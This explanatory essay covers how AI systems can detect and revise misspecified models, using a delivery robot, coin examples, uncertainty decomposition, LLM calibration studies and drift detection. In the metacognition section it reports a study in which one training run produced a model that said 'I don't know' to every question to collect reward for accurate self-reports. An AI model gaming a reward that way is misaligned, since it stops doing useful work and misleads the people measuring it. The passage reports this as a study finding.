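# Designing AI systems to question their own models rather than optimise a fixed objective

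## What it means for an AI system to question its own model

An AI system that acts in the world usually relies on a model and an objective. The model is the set of assumptions it uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will do. The objective is the quantity its designers built or trained it to maximise, such as a reward. In most present systems, both stay fixed while the system runs. Researchers in open-world learning, world-model revision and some older branches of AI study systems that check whether their model still fits and, when it does not, work out which assumption failed and change it. Here, "questioning" means this procedure and does not imply doubt as a mental state.

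### A robot and a missing bridge

Suppose a delivery robot's map still shows a river footbridge that the council took down on Sunday. On Monday the planner, the part of the software that chooses routes, picks the route over the footbridge because it is the shortest on the map.

The robot's behaviour at the riverbank depends on what else the engineers built. If nothing compares the camera image with the map, the robot drives into the water. If an obstacle detector stops it, the robot may wait and retry, which would be right if a parked van were in the way. A better planner marks the stretch as blocked and replans over the road bridge upstream, and the parcel arrives late. But on Tuesday the planner starts from the same map and sends the robot to the footbridge again.

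When a system that questions its model finds an empty riverbank where its map shows a bridge, it considers possible causes (a temporary obstruction, a faulty camera, an error about its own position, a bridge that no longer exists). It then looks for observations that tell them apart, such as a second view from further along the bank. If the bridge is gone, the system deletes it from the map. It might also trust the map's other old entries less, since they could be out of date for the same reason.

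Suppose the designers foresaw obstructions and let the robot's software learn how often the footbridge is blocked, but limited the possible rates to between 0 and 20 per cent of mornings. Those rates are the robot's hypothesis class, the set of explanations it can represent. If the bridge is gone, the correct rate is 100 per cent. The software gives that rate no probability, whatever the camera records, because it is outside the class. The class is then misspecified, meaning that no hypothesis in it is correct.

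Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, give this condition an exact form, which they adapt from economic theory. Their agent chooses an action $a$, the world returns a consequence with true distribution $Q(\cdot|a)$, and the agent can represent only the distributions $Q_\theta$. Its objective is a utility function over actions and consequences. The class is misspecified if, for some action,

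$$\min_{\theta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot|a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot|a)\big) > 0.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly one distribution predicts data from another, and is zero only when the two agree. For the robot, the divergence between the truth and a blockage rate of $\theta$ is $\ln(1/\theta)$. Its smallest value in the class is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, at $\theta = 0.2$.

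A learner in this position concentrates its posterior, the probabilities it gives its hypotheses after taking the data into account, on the wrong model that the evidence contradicts least. The robot's software therefore settles on a 20 per cent chance of closure and predicts an open bridge four mornings in five. Suppose the footbridge route takes 10 minutes, the detour 25, and a failed attempt followed by the detour 35. Trying the footbridge first then has an expected time of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 35 = 15 minutes, which is less than the detour's 25. The planner reasons correctly from the wrong model, so it sends the robot to the river every morning, and every trip takes 35 minutes.

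The robot still has evidence that something is wrong. Even at a 20 per cent rate, the probability of thirty blocked mornings in a row is about one in a billion trillion. Such a run is an anomaly, meaning an observation or series of observations that should almost never occur under the current model. The robot lacks a step for model revision, which is a change to the assumptions or to the hypothesis class itself.

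### Three responses to surprise

When an observation doesn't match a prediction, a system can shift probability among the hypotheses it already has. This is ordinary learning, and it is usually the right response. If a route is blocked one morning, the system should slightly raise its estimate of how often blockages occur, without changing its map.

A system can also revise its model. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works that has not yet been peer reviewed, distinguishes this from planning by whether replanning can fix the problem. In the survey's scheme, a system that simulates the results of its actions before choosing among them still works within a fixed model. It needs a further capability when its predictions fail systematically and no new plan within the existing structure helps, because the model class is too narrow and better parameter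 values would not be enough. The failures must be systematic because a robot that redrew its map after every odd camera frame would delete bridges whenever fog hid them.

Revising the objective is a separate problem from correcting the map. If the full round without the footbridge needs more charge than the battery holds, the robot cannot deliver every parcel by noon, and even a perfect map does not determine what it should aim for instead. Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, raises this problem with a drone whose damaged rotors put some mission goals out of reach. He compares it with an Olympic runner who injures a knee and learns to find value in golf or coaching. He argues that a complete theory must cover changes in an agent's motives as well as in its model of the environment.

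Not every design lets a system revise its goals. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) keeps the instruction and the test of success constant while changing the environment, and counts only recoveries that complete the original task. This is the safer default for an owner, since a robot that could rewrite its goals whenever they became hard to meet would be of little use.

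Sometimes an AI system seems to change its objective when it has only changed its belief about what the objective is. *OPINE-World* (2026) includes the reasoning log of an agent playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The agent correctly predicted that its plan would fill three cups at once, but the reward was zero. It checked whether it had run out of moves, found about 84 left, and concluded that filling the cups was not the winning condition. The agent had revised its belief about the game's reward, which had stayed the same throughout. This is one episode from an archive, so it doesn't show how often such reasoning succeeds. The computer scientist Stuart Russell bases his case against fixed objectives on treating the goal as something the machine has yet to learn. A harder problem, which researchers call model splintering, arises when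 a revised model no longer contains the concepts used to state the goal.

### The steps of a revision

A system that questions its own model has to detect that the model no longer fits, find the assumption that failed, repair it, and act safely in the meantime. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, proposed a similar architecture. Besides the element that pursues tasks, his agent has a monitoring element that compares observations with expectations, a diagnostic element that generates and weighs hypotheses about the cause of a mismatch, and a repair element that corrects the part at fault. In his example, an underwater vehicle veers to the right. The cause could be a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and the two call for different repairs. Langley also wants the agent to adapt quickly. It gets only limited experience of the changed world, so relearning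 everything from scratch is too slow, and it is wasteful when most of the old expertise still holds.

Chu and colleagues add conditions for a completed revision. The system must trace the failure to a cause using evidence that someone can replay. The fix must persist after the task ends. It must also pass tests before it takes effect, and there must be a way to roll it back. By this standard, the planner that marks the footbridge as blocked for one trip has not completed a revision.

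Langley's list has no separate element for acting safely between detecting a model's failure and repairing it, though a robot on a riverbank plainly needs one. Until the repair is done, the planner's forecasts come from the model that has just failed. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) explains that when a system chooses actions by their predicted results, a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

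### Engineers do most of the revising

For deployed systems, all of these steps take place, but people in an office do most of them. The robot's logs reach the company, an analyst notices late deliveries near the river, someone identifies the missing bridge, and the company sends a new map to the fleet. Correcting a learned model takes longer because engineers collect new data, retrain the model and test it before they release a replacement.

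In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, a March 2026 paper from Meta, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik's central complaint about present AI is that models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed, and that learning is "outsourced" to human experts. Developers optimise an objective over a fixed set of training data, and the deployed system then meets conditions unlike that data. A larger training set cannot fully solve this problem, because rare cases keep appearing and the world keeps changing. Fine-tuning on data closer to the intended use helps, but people still have to choose the data and decide when to do it. Liu, Robertson and colleagues made much the same point in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) about agents that wait for engineers to start each round of retraining.

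Dupoux and colleagues propose a controller that monitors signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, and switches the rest of the system between learning and acting. They call it a blueprint and have not built it. They would hardwire the controller's core rules, so even this system could not revise the procedure that decides when it learns.

An advantage of the present arrangement is that engineers can inspect a change before it reaches the fleet, and they answer for the result. Xu and colleagues would give designers more of this work. To address bad beliefs in language models, they propose shaping the hypothesis class in advance so that the system cannot represent the beliefs that justify unsafe behaviour. This suits dangers that the designers foresee, but it does not help with the bridge, where the hypothesis class leaves out a true belief.

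Current systems mostly lack the ability to question their own models. Language-model agents, which act in steps, using tools and reading the results, can change course within a task, but they do so unreliably. Singh and colleagues took computer-terminal tasks that an agent had solved, silently broke one assumption behind the solution (for instance, by making a folder read-only), and checked that the task was still solvable. Across seven models and three sets of tasks, average success fell by 16.5 to 30.7 percentage points. The agents often came across evidence of the change but failed to diagnose it.

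Giving an agent a simulator does not help much either. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that the model tested on visual questions tended to form one guess and then use the simulator to confirm it. When the guess was wrong, the simulator could produce a plausible scene that matched it, so the error remained. Similarly, a robot that simulates crossing the footbridge from its map will see a successful crossing even if the map is wrong. The paper recommends simulating several rival hypotheses and keeping the one whose predicted cues best match what the agent sees.

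A few research systems now revise their own models of the environment. *Memento 3* (2026) describes an agent that uses a language model to write a rulebook and a matching executable program, which serve as its hypothesis about the environment. The agent revises both and tests them against every recorded transition. In *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026), the model of the environment is a Python program that predicts what each legal action would do. The surrounding software checks the prediction after every step, and when outcomes contradict the program, it sends the errors to a language model for a rewrite. Both designs put the revisable assumptions in explicit code, where a failed prediction is easy to spot, and neither changes what the language model learned in training.

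### From belief revision to open-world learning

AI researchers worked on parts of this problem long before there were learned models to revise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, belief revision became a subject of its own in the mid-1980s, and one of its two roots was in computer science. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems of 1979 stored the reasons for each belief, so a program that dropped one belief could also drop whatever depended on it. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what became the standard formal theory, known by their initials as AGM. It sets conditions on any rational change of belief and favours changes that preserve as much as possible of what was already believed.

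Suppose the robot believes that its map is current, that the map shows a bridge here, and that if both are true, there is a bridge here. Its camera shows open water. If the robot accepts this observation, it must give up at least one of the three beliefs to stay consistent, but logic alone does not determine which. AGM always accepts the new information, while later variants allow a system to reject it, as a robot with a dirty lens sometimes should. Both approaches assume that the robot can already express the belief that fails. It cannot retract "the map is current" if its language never contained that sentence.

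Researchers in automated diagnosis studied how to work out which part of a system is at fault. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), Reiter defined the task as finding the components whose abnormal behaviour would explain a conflict between a system's description and an observation. This assumes that the description is right and the device is broken. The robot's situation is the reverse, because its description of the river is wrong. Diagnosis programs were also limited by their hypothesis class. Hamscher and Davis observed in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting* (1987) that components fail in ways the programs of the day did not hypothesise and so could not diagnose.

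In a 2019 paper, Langley listed diagnosis, theory revision, reasoning about one's own reasoning and several other research traditions, and judged that none was enough alone. He called on researchers to combine them in one agent, and drew on a new programme on novelty at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Later researchers, from Liu and colleagues to Dupoux and colleagues, share his complaint, but their proposals put more weight on learning and less on hand-built knowledge.

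### Two claims to test

Advocates of this approach claim that questioning a model differs in kind from uncertainty estimation, which attaches a confidence to each prediction from within the current model. One reply is that designers could instead enlarge the hypothesis class, the set of possibilities the system considers. Had they included "bridge removed" with prior odds of one in 100,000, each blocked morning would have multiplied those odds by at least five. After nine mornings, the odds in favour of removal would have been about 20 to 1 or higher, without any revision of the class. The claim therefore depends on whether designers can list in advance everything that might go wrong, and on what a system should do when they have not.

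The other claim is that training systems to question their models makes them more robust, meaning that their performance drops less after an unannounced change. Singh and colleagues offer some early support for this. Training agents on altered environments improved their success on altered tasks they had not seen, but it also improved their success on ordinary tasks, so part of the gain may be general skill. A convincing test has to separate gains in general skill from a better response to change.

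## How questioning a model differs from estimating uncertainty

Whether questioning a model really differs from estimating uncertainty depends on what an uncertainty estimate measures. The standard Bayesian method starts with a set of hypotheses $\theta$, each of which gives a probability for the next observation $y$. After seeing data $D$, the system holds a posterior $p(\theta\mid D)$, and it predicts by averaging the hypotheses' forecasts with those weights. The entropy $H$ of the averaged forecast measures how unpredictable the next observation is. In bits, entropy is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for the flip of a fair coin. The total splits into two parts:

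$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y\mid D)\big]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid D)}\,H\big[p(y\mid\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(y;\theta\mid D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is how unpredictable the next observation would still be if the system knew which hypothesis was right, averaged over the hypotheses. The epistemic part is the remainder. It equals the mutual information between the next observation and the hypothesis, which is how much that observation would reduce, on average, the system's uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. It is zero when only one hypothesis is left, or when all the remaining hypotheses make the same forecast.

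Designers use the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to decide what a system should do. High epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect more data or ask a person, while high aleatoric uncertainty suggests that more data would not help. Exact posteriors are rarely practical to compute for neural networks, so engineers often use a deep ensemble. They train the same network several times from different random starting points and treat disagreement among the copies as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

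### A coin that alternates

Suppose a system considers two hypotheses about a coin, that it is fair or that it lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and gives them equal prior probability. It then sees 100 flips that strictly alternate between heads and tails. The fair coin gives this sequence a probability of $0.5^{100}$, and the biased coin gives it $0.7^{50}\times 0.3^{50}$, or $0.21^{50}$. The ratio is $(0.25/0.21)^{50}$, so the posterior favours the fair coin by about 6,100 to 1. In bits, the uncertainty about the next flip is:

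| | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any flips | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.030 |
| After 100 alternating flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.00002 |

The tiny epistemic uncertainty means only that the system has almost settled on one of its two hypotheses, both of which are wrong. Under the hypothesis it favours, 99 alternations in a row have a probability of $2^{-99}$, or about one in $6\times10^{29}$. Simple statistical tests would detect the pattern, but this calculation only compares the two hypotheses with each other.

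A model that took the previous flip into account would predict every flip after the first. This system instead treats the full bit of uncertainty in each flip as irreducible noise, and a designer who trusted this classification would stop looking for a better model. More flips from the same coin make the error worse, because each further pair multiplies the odds in favour of the fair coin by 1.19. The system will never ask for help if it does so only when its epistemic uncertainty is high.

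### The least bad hypothesis

When every hypothesis in the class is wrong, the posterior still concentrates on the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. The coin system and the delivery robot's software are both examples.

Credible sets also lose their guarantee under misspecification. A 95 per cent credible set is a range of parameter values that holds 95 per cent of the posterior. If the class contains the truth and data are plentiful, it also contains the true value in about 95 per cent of repeated experiments. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, cite a 2012 result by Kleijn and van der Vaart that this fails when the class excludes the truth, so the sets may contain the right value too often or too rarely.

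Both errors can occur when a system estimates a coin's long-run share of heads from a flat prior, assuming independent flips. A coin that alternates between heads and tails gives exactly 50 heads in every 100 flips, so the system's 95 per cent set always contains the right answer. Suppose instead that a machine flips a fair coin once, reports the result ten times, and then flips again. Its 100 reports contain only ten independent results, and the 95 per cent set contains the right answer only about a quarter of the time.

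Ensembles share this weakness. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022) point out in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* that the members usually come from the same hypothesis class, so adding more of them may still not include the true model. If every member makes the same mistake, their agreement can be mistaken for knowledge. Kato and colleagues also describe a self-driving car at a point where its lane splits in two. The correct forecast has two peaks, one for each branch. A model that assumes a single bell curve predicts the average and steers the car between the lanes, and its epistemic uncertainty does not reveal the error.

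Part of the disagreement is about how to define epistemic uncertainty. Kato and colleagues found that some authors include misspecification, while most leave it out, often without saying so. Under the broader definition, epistemic uncertainty includes everything that a better model could remove, so the alternating coin has a full bit of it. But the system cannot calculate this quantity from its posterior, which covers only the hypotheses in its class.

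### Measuring the error directly

Lahlou and colleagues adopt the broader definition and estimate the quantity from a predictor's actual mistakes. Let $R(f,x)$ be the expected error of a predictor $f$ on input $x$. Even the best possible predictor has some expected error, $A(x)$, because outcomes are partly random. The difference is the excess risk:

$$\mathrm{ER}(f,x) = R(f,x) - A(x).$$

Excess risk includes error from having too little data and error from using the wrong hypothesis class. Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP) estimates it by training a second model to predict the first model's errors on data the first model was not trained on, then subtracting an estimate of the noise. When a system learns continually and has no data to hold out, DEUP tests the current predictor on each new observation before adding it to the training set.

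An example with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that produces error bars along with its predictions, illustrates the method. When it was fitted to points at both ends of a range, the true curve ran well outside the error bars in the gap between the two ends. Refitting it with five more points shrank the error bars to almost nothing everywhere. An error predictor trained on the first model's mistakes gave more reasonable estimates and marked the gap as a place to explore.

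DEUP depends on a good estimate of the noise, as the alternating coin shows. A forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on every flip. One way to estimate noise is to repeat a measurement at the same input and take the variance of the results. If the input contains nothing about the previous flip, half the results are heads and half are tails. Their variance is about 0.25, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero again.

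If the input includes the previous flip, a tail always follows a head, so the variance is zero and DEUP counts the whole 0.25 as epistemic. Lahlou and colleagues also allow designers to set the noise to zero when they cannot estimate it, but this gives the alternating coin and a fair coin the same high score. DEUP can therefore correct for a model that uses the right inputs badly, but not for an unrecorded input.

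### Keeping uncertainty from vanishing

*Prediction-Centric Uncertainty Quantification via MMD* (Shen, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, overconfident predictions from deterministic models. Many scientific models are deterministic, so each parameter setting gives one prediction, and researchers add only measurement noise. These models are nearly always simplifications. As data accumulate, the posterior collapses onto the best-fitting parameter value, and the model's prediction becomes certain even though it is still wrong. The posterior also collapses under most generalised versions of Bayesian inference, including those designed to resist outliers.

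Suppose the delivery robot's model assumes one fixed journey time for a route, plus about a minute of measurement noise. In fact, the journey takes 10 minutes when a level crossing is open and 20 when it is closed, and the two are equally common. The Bayesian posterior converges on 15 minutes, a time that never occurs, and narrows with every trip.

The collapse happens because ordinary inference scores each parameter value by how well it fits all the data alone. Shen and colleagues instead score a whole distribution $Q$ over parameter values by how well the resulting mixture of predictions matches the observed data $P_n$:

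$$Q_n=\arg\min_{Q}\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_n,P_Q)+\lambda_n\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,Q_0),\qquad P_Q=\int P_\theta\,dQ(\theta).$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions. The second term, weighted by $\lambda_n$, keeps $Q$ close to a starting distribution $Q_0$, much as a prior does. For the robot, the best mixture puts weight near 10 minutes and near 20. More trips do not remove this spread, because the journey times themselves are spread out. If one parameter value could reproduce the true distribution, the best match would put all its weight on that value, so uncertainty can still disappear when the model is right.

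In a case study of protein signalling in cells, Shen and colleagues report that Bayesian and generalised Bayesian methods led to overconfidence in the effect of a drug treatment. Their own method still does not find the cause of the spread. It would improve the robot's forecast of its arrival times without identifying the level crossing. It would not help with the alternating coin either if it treated each flip as a separate observation, because a fair-coin model already matches the even split between heads and tails but misses the pattern in their order.

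### Would a richer set of hypotheses be enough?

A Bayesian can reply, as for the missing bridge, that the system needed more hypotheses. This works very well for the coin. If the system starts with prior odds of one in a million for the hypothesis that flips strictly alternate, each flip after the first doubles those odds against the fair coin. After 21 flips, the alternating hypothesis is the more probable of the two.

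The designer can include the hypothesis that each flip differs from the last with some fixed but unknown probability, without having to think of strict alternation. If every value of that probability is equally likely beforehand, this hypothesis gives the 100 alternating flips a probability of 1 in 200, compared with $2^{-100}$ for the fair coin.

Richer classes are harder to fit, however. A model in which each flip depends on the previous ten needs 1,024 separate probabilities, far more than 100 flips can determine. Kato and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a larger class is more likely to contain the truth, but the best model within it is harder to find. Changing the class can even move it further from the truth unless the new class contains the old one. These problems remain with neural networks. A large enough network can in theory represent almost any function, but it may have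 to be impractically large, and training may not find the right function.

A simpler option is to add a single hypothesis that means "none of the above". To update the probability of this catch-all, the system needs to know how probable the catch-all makes the data (its likelihood), but "something else" makes no specific predictions. Treating all sequences as equally likely, the obvious choice, gives each sequence of 100 flips a probability of $2^{-100}$, the same as the fair coin does. No sequence of flips could then raise the catch-all's probability relative to the fair coin's.

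No likelihood can give every sequence a higher probability than the fair coin does, because the probabilities of all possible sequences must add up to one. A catch-all hypothesis that gives more probability to alternating sequences must give less to others. Someone has to decide which patterns to favour, and the catch-all then becomes an ordinary set of extra hypotheses. A fixed alarm for improbable data does not help either. Any particular sequence of 40 fair flips has a probability below one in a trillion, so an alarm set at that level would go off every time.

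The catch-all works better when the existing hypotheses make firm predictions. The robot's software put the chance of the footbridge being blocked on any morning at 20 per cent or less. If the catch-all gave each morning's result a probability of one half, its odds against the existing hypotheses would rise by a factor of at least 2.5 with every blocked morning. Starting from one in 100,000, the odds would be at least 23 to 1 in its favour after 16 blocked mornings. The explicit hypothesis that the bridge had gone reached similar odds after nine. A vague alternative can therefore expose a model that makes confident, wrong predictions, but it can't expose one that attributes every result to chance, and it gives the robot no guidance on what to do next.

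AI alignment researchers raise another objection in work on model splintering, the problem of goals whose concepts break down when a model changes. They concede that, in hindsight, one can describe a change of theory as Bayesian updating over a rich enough set of hypotheses. But building that set requires already knowing which feature was missing, and finding that feature is the hard part. In the coin example, the missing feature is the previous flip, and nothing in the posterior over the two original hypotheses indicates it.

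The same argument applies to AIXI, a theoretical ideal reasoner that considers every program that might produce its observations and is impossible to run on a real computer. Given evidence for quantum mechanics, AIXI would shift probability from programs that reproduce classical physics to programs that reproduce quantum physics. It shifts probability between programs after every observation, so nothing in the algorithm would distinguish this shift from the others.

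If prediction is all that matters, this is hardly a defect, since AIXI would still predict quantum experiments well. It matters when something else depends on the structure of the model, such as a goal stated in the old theory's terms, or a rule that the agent should stop and ask a person when its basic assumptions change. A Bayesian could add a monitor that detects large shifts of probability between very different programs. That would answer the objection in principle, but the designers would have to define "very different", and the monitor would be an extra procedure beyond computing the posterior.

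The claim that questioning a model differs in kind from estimating uncertainty is therefore too strong for an ideal reasoner that already has every hypothesis, but it holds in practice for a real system with a limited set. The posterior can rank the hypotheses in that set, but some other procedure has to detect that they all fit badly and propose new ones. Designers can reduce this difference when they know what sort of feature might be missing, as they could for the coin.

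### Training language models to predict their own accuracy

Language models allow a direct test of how much a system can learn about its own errors. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering, their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Accuracy meant the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The test questions came from categories left out of training.

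Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first comes from the models' written answers and the second from a probe, a small component that reads a model's internal activity.

The researchers then asked what the trained confidence reflected. They compared accuracy with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's answers are. For a question with $M$ options, consistency is $1 - H/\log M$, where $H$ is the entropy of the answer distribution. It is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when the model always picks the same option. If a model puts 97 per cent on one of four options and 1 per cent on each of the others, its consistency is about 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy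 is 97 per cent if that option is right and 1 per cent if it is wrong.

Confidence tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data and consistency on questions further from it. For Qwen3.5-9B on unfamiliar medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence again tracked consistency.

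This matters most when a model is confidently wrong. Qwen3.5-9B greatly overestimated its accuracy on many of the medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Its estimate never fell below 25 per cent, the score for guessing, although its accuracy was often lower. The coin system failed in a similar way, because its low epistemic uncertainty showed only that it had settled on an answer. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model. To catch them in an unfamiliar field, a designer needs outside evidence, such as a measurement or a tool's output that contradicts the answer.

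Consistency is still a useful signal, especially in models that are usually right when they are consistent, and it was the signal that carried over to new subjects. The study tested small models, compressed to save memory, on multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning, so larger models that reason at length may behave differently.

Other work also casts doubt on the idea that a model has special knowledge of its own errors. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that a language model predicting whether its own answers are correct generally does no better than an unrelated language model. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) reports that training improved confidence estimates in new subjects, including medicine and law, but not in new kinds of task. Training models to rate their confidence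 on single questions did not improve their pairwise comparisons, nor did training on comparisons improve the ratings. Training on several tasks at once gave broader gains.

The way developers reward a model also affects its confidence. According to *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, standard reinforcement learning worsened calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The researchers address this by adding a Brier score to the reward, which penalises confident wrong answers and needlessly unsure correct ones.

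Good calibration does not mean that a model can pick out its errors, however. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time can say "80 per cent" to every question and be perfectly calibrated, without identifying a single mistake. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, therefore measure how well a model separates the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. They ask it a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer. The score is

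$$d'_{\text{type2}} = \Phi^{-1}\big(P(\text{yes}\mid\text{correct})\big)-\Phi^{-1}\big(P(\text{yes}\mid\text{incorrect})\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. A score of zero means that the model claims to know the answer just as often when it is wrong as when it is right. Park and colleagues treat a score of about 1 as moderate.

The researchers' training method makes many copies of a model with small random changes to its weights, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the copies that did best. A correct answer earns one point, and so does an accurate report of whether the model knows the answer. Both rewards turned out to be necessary. When the researchers rewarded only accurate reports, one training run produced a model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question, which made its reports easy to get right.

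Training with both rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5 3B, a model with three billion parameters, from 0.29 to 1.02 on trivia questions. Ordinary calibration training cut the same model's calibration error from 73.3 to 2.1 per cent, but raised its score only to 0.41. The models trained by Park and colleagues also improved on three other sets of questions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved in Chinese, Korean and Spanish after training only in English.

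To check that the smaller model was not just recognising familiar topics, the researchers taught it facts about invented events and then gave it the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia. Its score on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

These results look more hopeful than those of Yax and colleagues because the models' self-knowledge carried over to new material, but the two sets of findings are compatible. Any signal that tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones will raise $d'_{\text{type2}}$, and consistency does this whenever a model's consistent answers are mostly right. Controls for familiar topics and for a habit of saying "yes" do not rule out this effect. Even after training, Qwen2.5 3B was wrong on about 30 per cent of the questions it claimed to know.

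A sharper test would use only questions that a model always answers the same way, some correctly and some incorrectly. If the model labelled both kinds as known equally often, the training would have taught it to report how consistent its answers are. If it labelled the ones it gets wrong as known less often, it would have learned something about its confident errors that consistency alone cannot provide.

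## Detecting that a model no longer fits

A system needs a test separate from the posterior to detect that all of its hypotheses fit badly. Nearly every such test compares what happened with what the model predicted and checks whether the gap is too large to be due to chance. Even a correct model can assign a low probability to every long sequence, so the designer has to choose some feature of the data and work out how much it varies when the model is right.

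### Comparing real data with simulated data

The posterior predictive check works for any model that can generate data:

1. Fit the model to the data $D$, which gives a posterior over its parameters.
2. Draw a parameter value from the posterior and use it to simulate a dataset of the same size.
3. Reduce the simulated dataset to one number, the test statistic $T$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
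5. Compute $T$ for the real data and see where it falls among the simulated values.

Statisticians often report the result as the share of simulated datasets $D^{\text{rep}}$ whose statistic is at least as large as the real one:

$$p = P\big(T(D^{\text{rep}})\ge T(D)\mid D\big).$$

A share near 0 or 1 means that the model hardly ever produces data like these, as far as $T$ can measure.

For the coin that alternated for 100 flips, the posterior had settled on the fair coin, so nearly every simulation uses one. Let $T$ be the number of switches between heads and tails. The simulations average 49.5 switches, and about 95 per cent of them have between 40 and 59. The real sequence has 99, ten standard deviations above the average, so the check reveals a misfit that the system's epistemic uncertainty did not.

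If $T$ is the number of heads, however, the real value is 50, in the middle of the simulated values, and the model passes. Someone had to suspect that the order of the flips mattered to count switches instead. This still requires less than a richer hypothesis class does, because counting switches also catches a coin that tends to repeat itself, and nobody has to write down a probability model for either kind of coin. But a sequence that repeats two heads and two tails has 50 heads and 49 switches in 100 flips, so both statistics look normal even though the sequence is perfectly predictable.

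A check can also pass because the model was fitted to the same statistic that the check compares. Suppose a system estimates a coin's share of heads from 100 flips, and someone swaps the coin after 90 heads in a row, so the last ten flips are tails. The fitted model simulates about 90 heads per 100 flips, which matches the data, so a check on the number of heads passes. Fitting the model to the first 50 flips and checking it on the other 50 would expose the change.

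### Adding up small errors

A running system receives its data one observation at a time. If it judges each one separately, it will miss a small but lasting change, because no single error is large enough to stand out. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, comes from factory quality control and adds up errors that point in the same direction. Let $z_t$ be the prediction error at time $t$, divided by its usual standard deviation. Starting from $C_0=0$, the rule computes

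$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_t>h$. A matching sum tracks errors in the other direction. The allowance $k$ makes the sum drift back towards zero while the model is right. The floor at zero prevents a long run of good predictions from building up credit that would delay the next alarm.

Suppose a delivery route usually takes 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of one minute, until roadworks add about a minute to every trip. With $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, the next ten trips might look like this:

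| Trip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 11.2 | 10.4 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 11.5 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| $C_t$ | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.0 |

No trip is more than two standard deviations late, yet the sum passes 5 on the tenth.

That delay is typical. A table from JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives an average of 10.4 readings to catch a shift of one standard deviation with these settings, and one false alarm every 465 readings when nothing has changed. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the same false-alarm figure for a chart that tracks both directions. In the JMP table, the older Shewhart chart, which judges each reading separately, has a false alarm every 370 readings and needs 44 to catch the same shift. For a shift of three standard deviations,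 the Shewhart chart is slightly faster, at 2.0 readings against 2.6, because a single reading is then often enough.

An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund provides an independent check. With an allowance of 0.5, the average interval between false alarms is about $e^{h+1.166}-h-2.166$ readings, and the delay in catching a one-deviation shift is about $2h+0.33$. For a threshold of 5 this gives 469 and 10.3, close to the published figures. It also shows what other thresholds would cost:

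| Threshold $h$ | Readings between false alarms | Readings to catch the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 6 |
| 4 | 169 | 8 |
| 5 | 469 | 10 |
| 6 | 1,286 | 12 |
| 8 | 9,556 | 16 |

Raising the threshold by one unit delays detection by two readings and makes false alarms almost three times rarer. For a robot that takes 20 readings a second, a false alarm every 465 readings means one every 23 seconds. Raising the threshold to about 13.2 would reduce that to one a day and still allow the robot to detect the shift in 1.3 seconds.

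These figures apply to independent, normally distributed errors with a known spread. A robot's errors a twentieth of a second apart are rarely independent, since a gust of wind or a poor camera angle affects many readings in a row. Such errors add up just as those from a real change do, so false alarms would be more frequent than in the table. Engineers therefore have to set the threshold from recordings of the system in normal use.

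### When a person's corrections fit no objective

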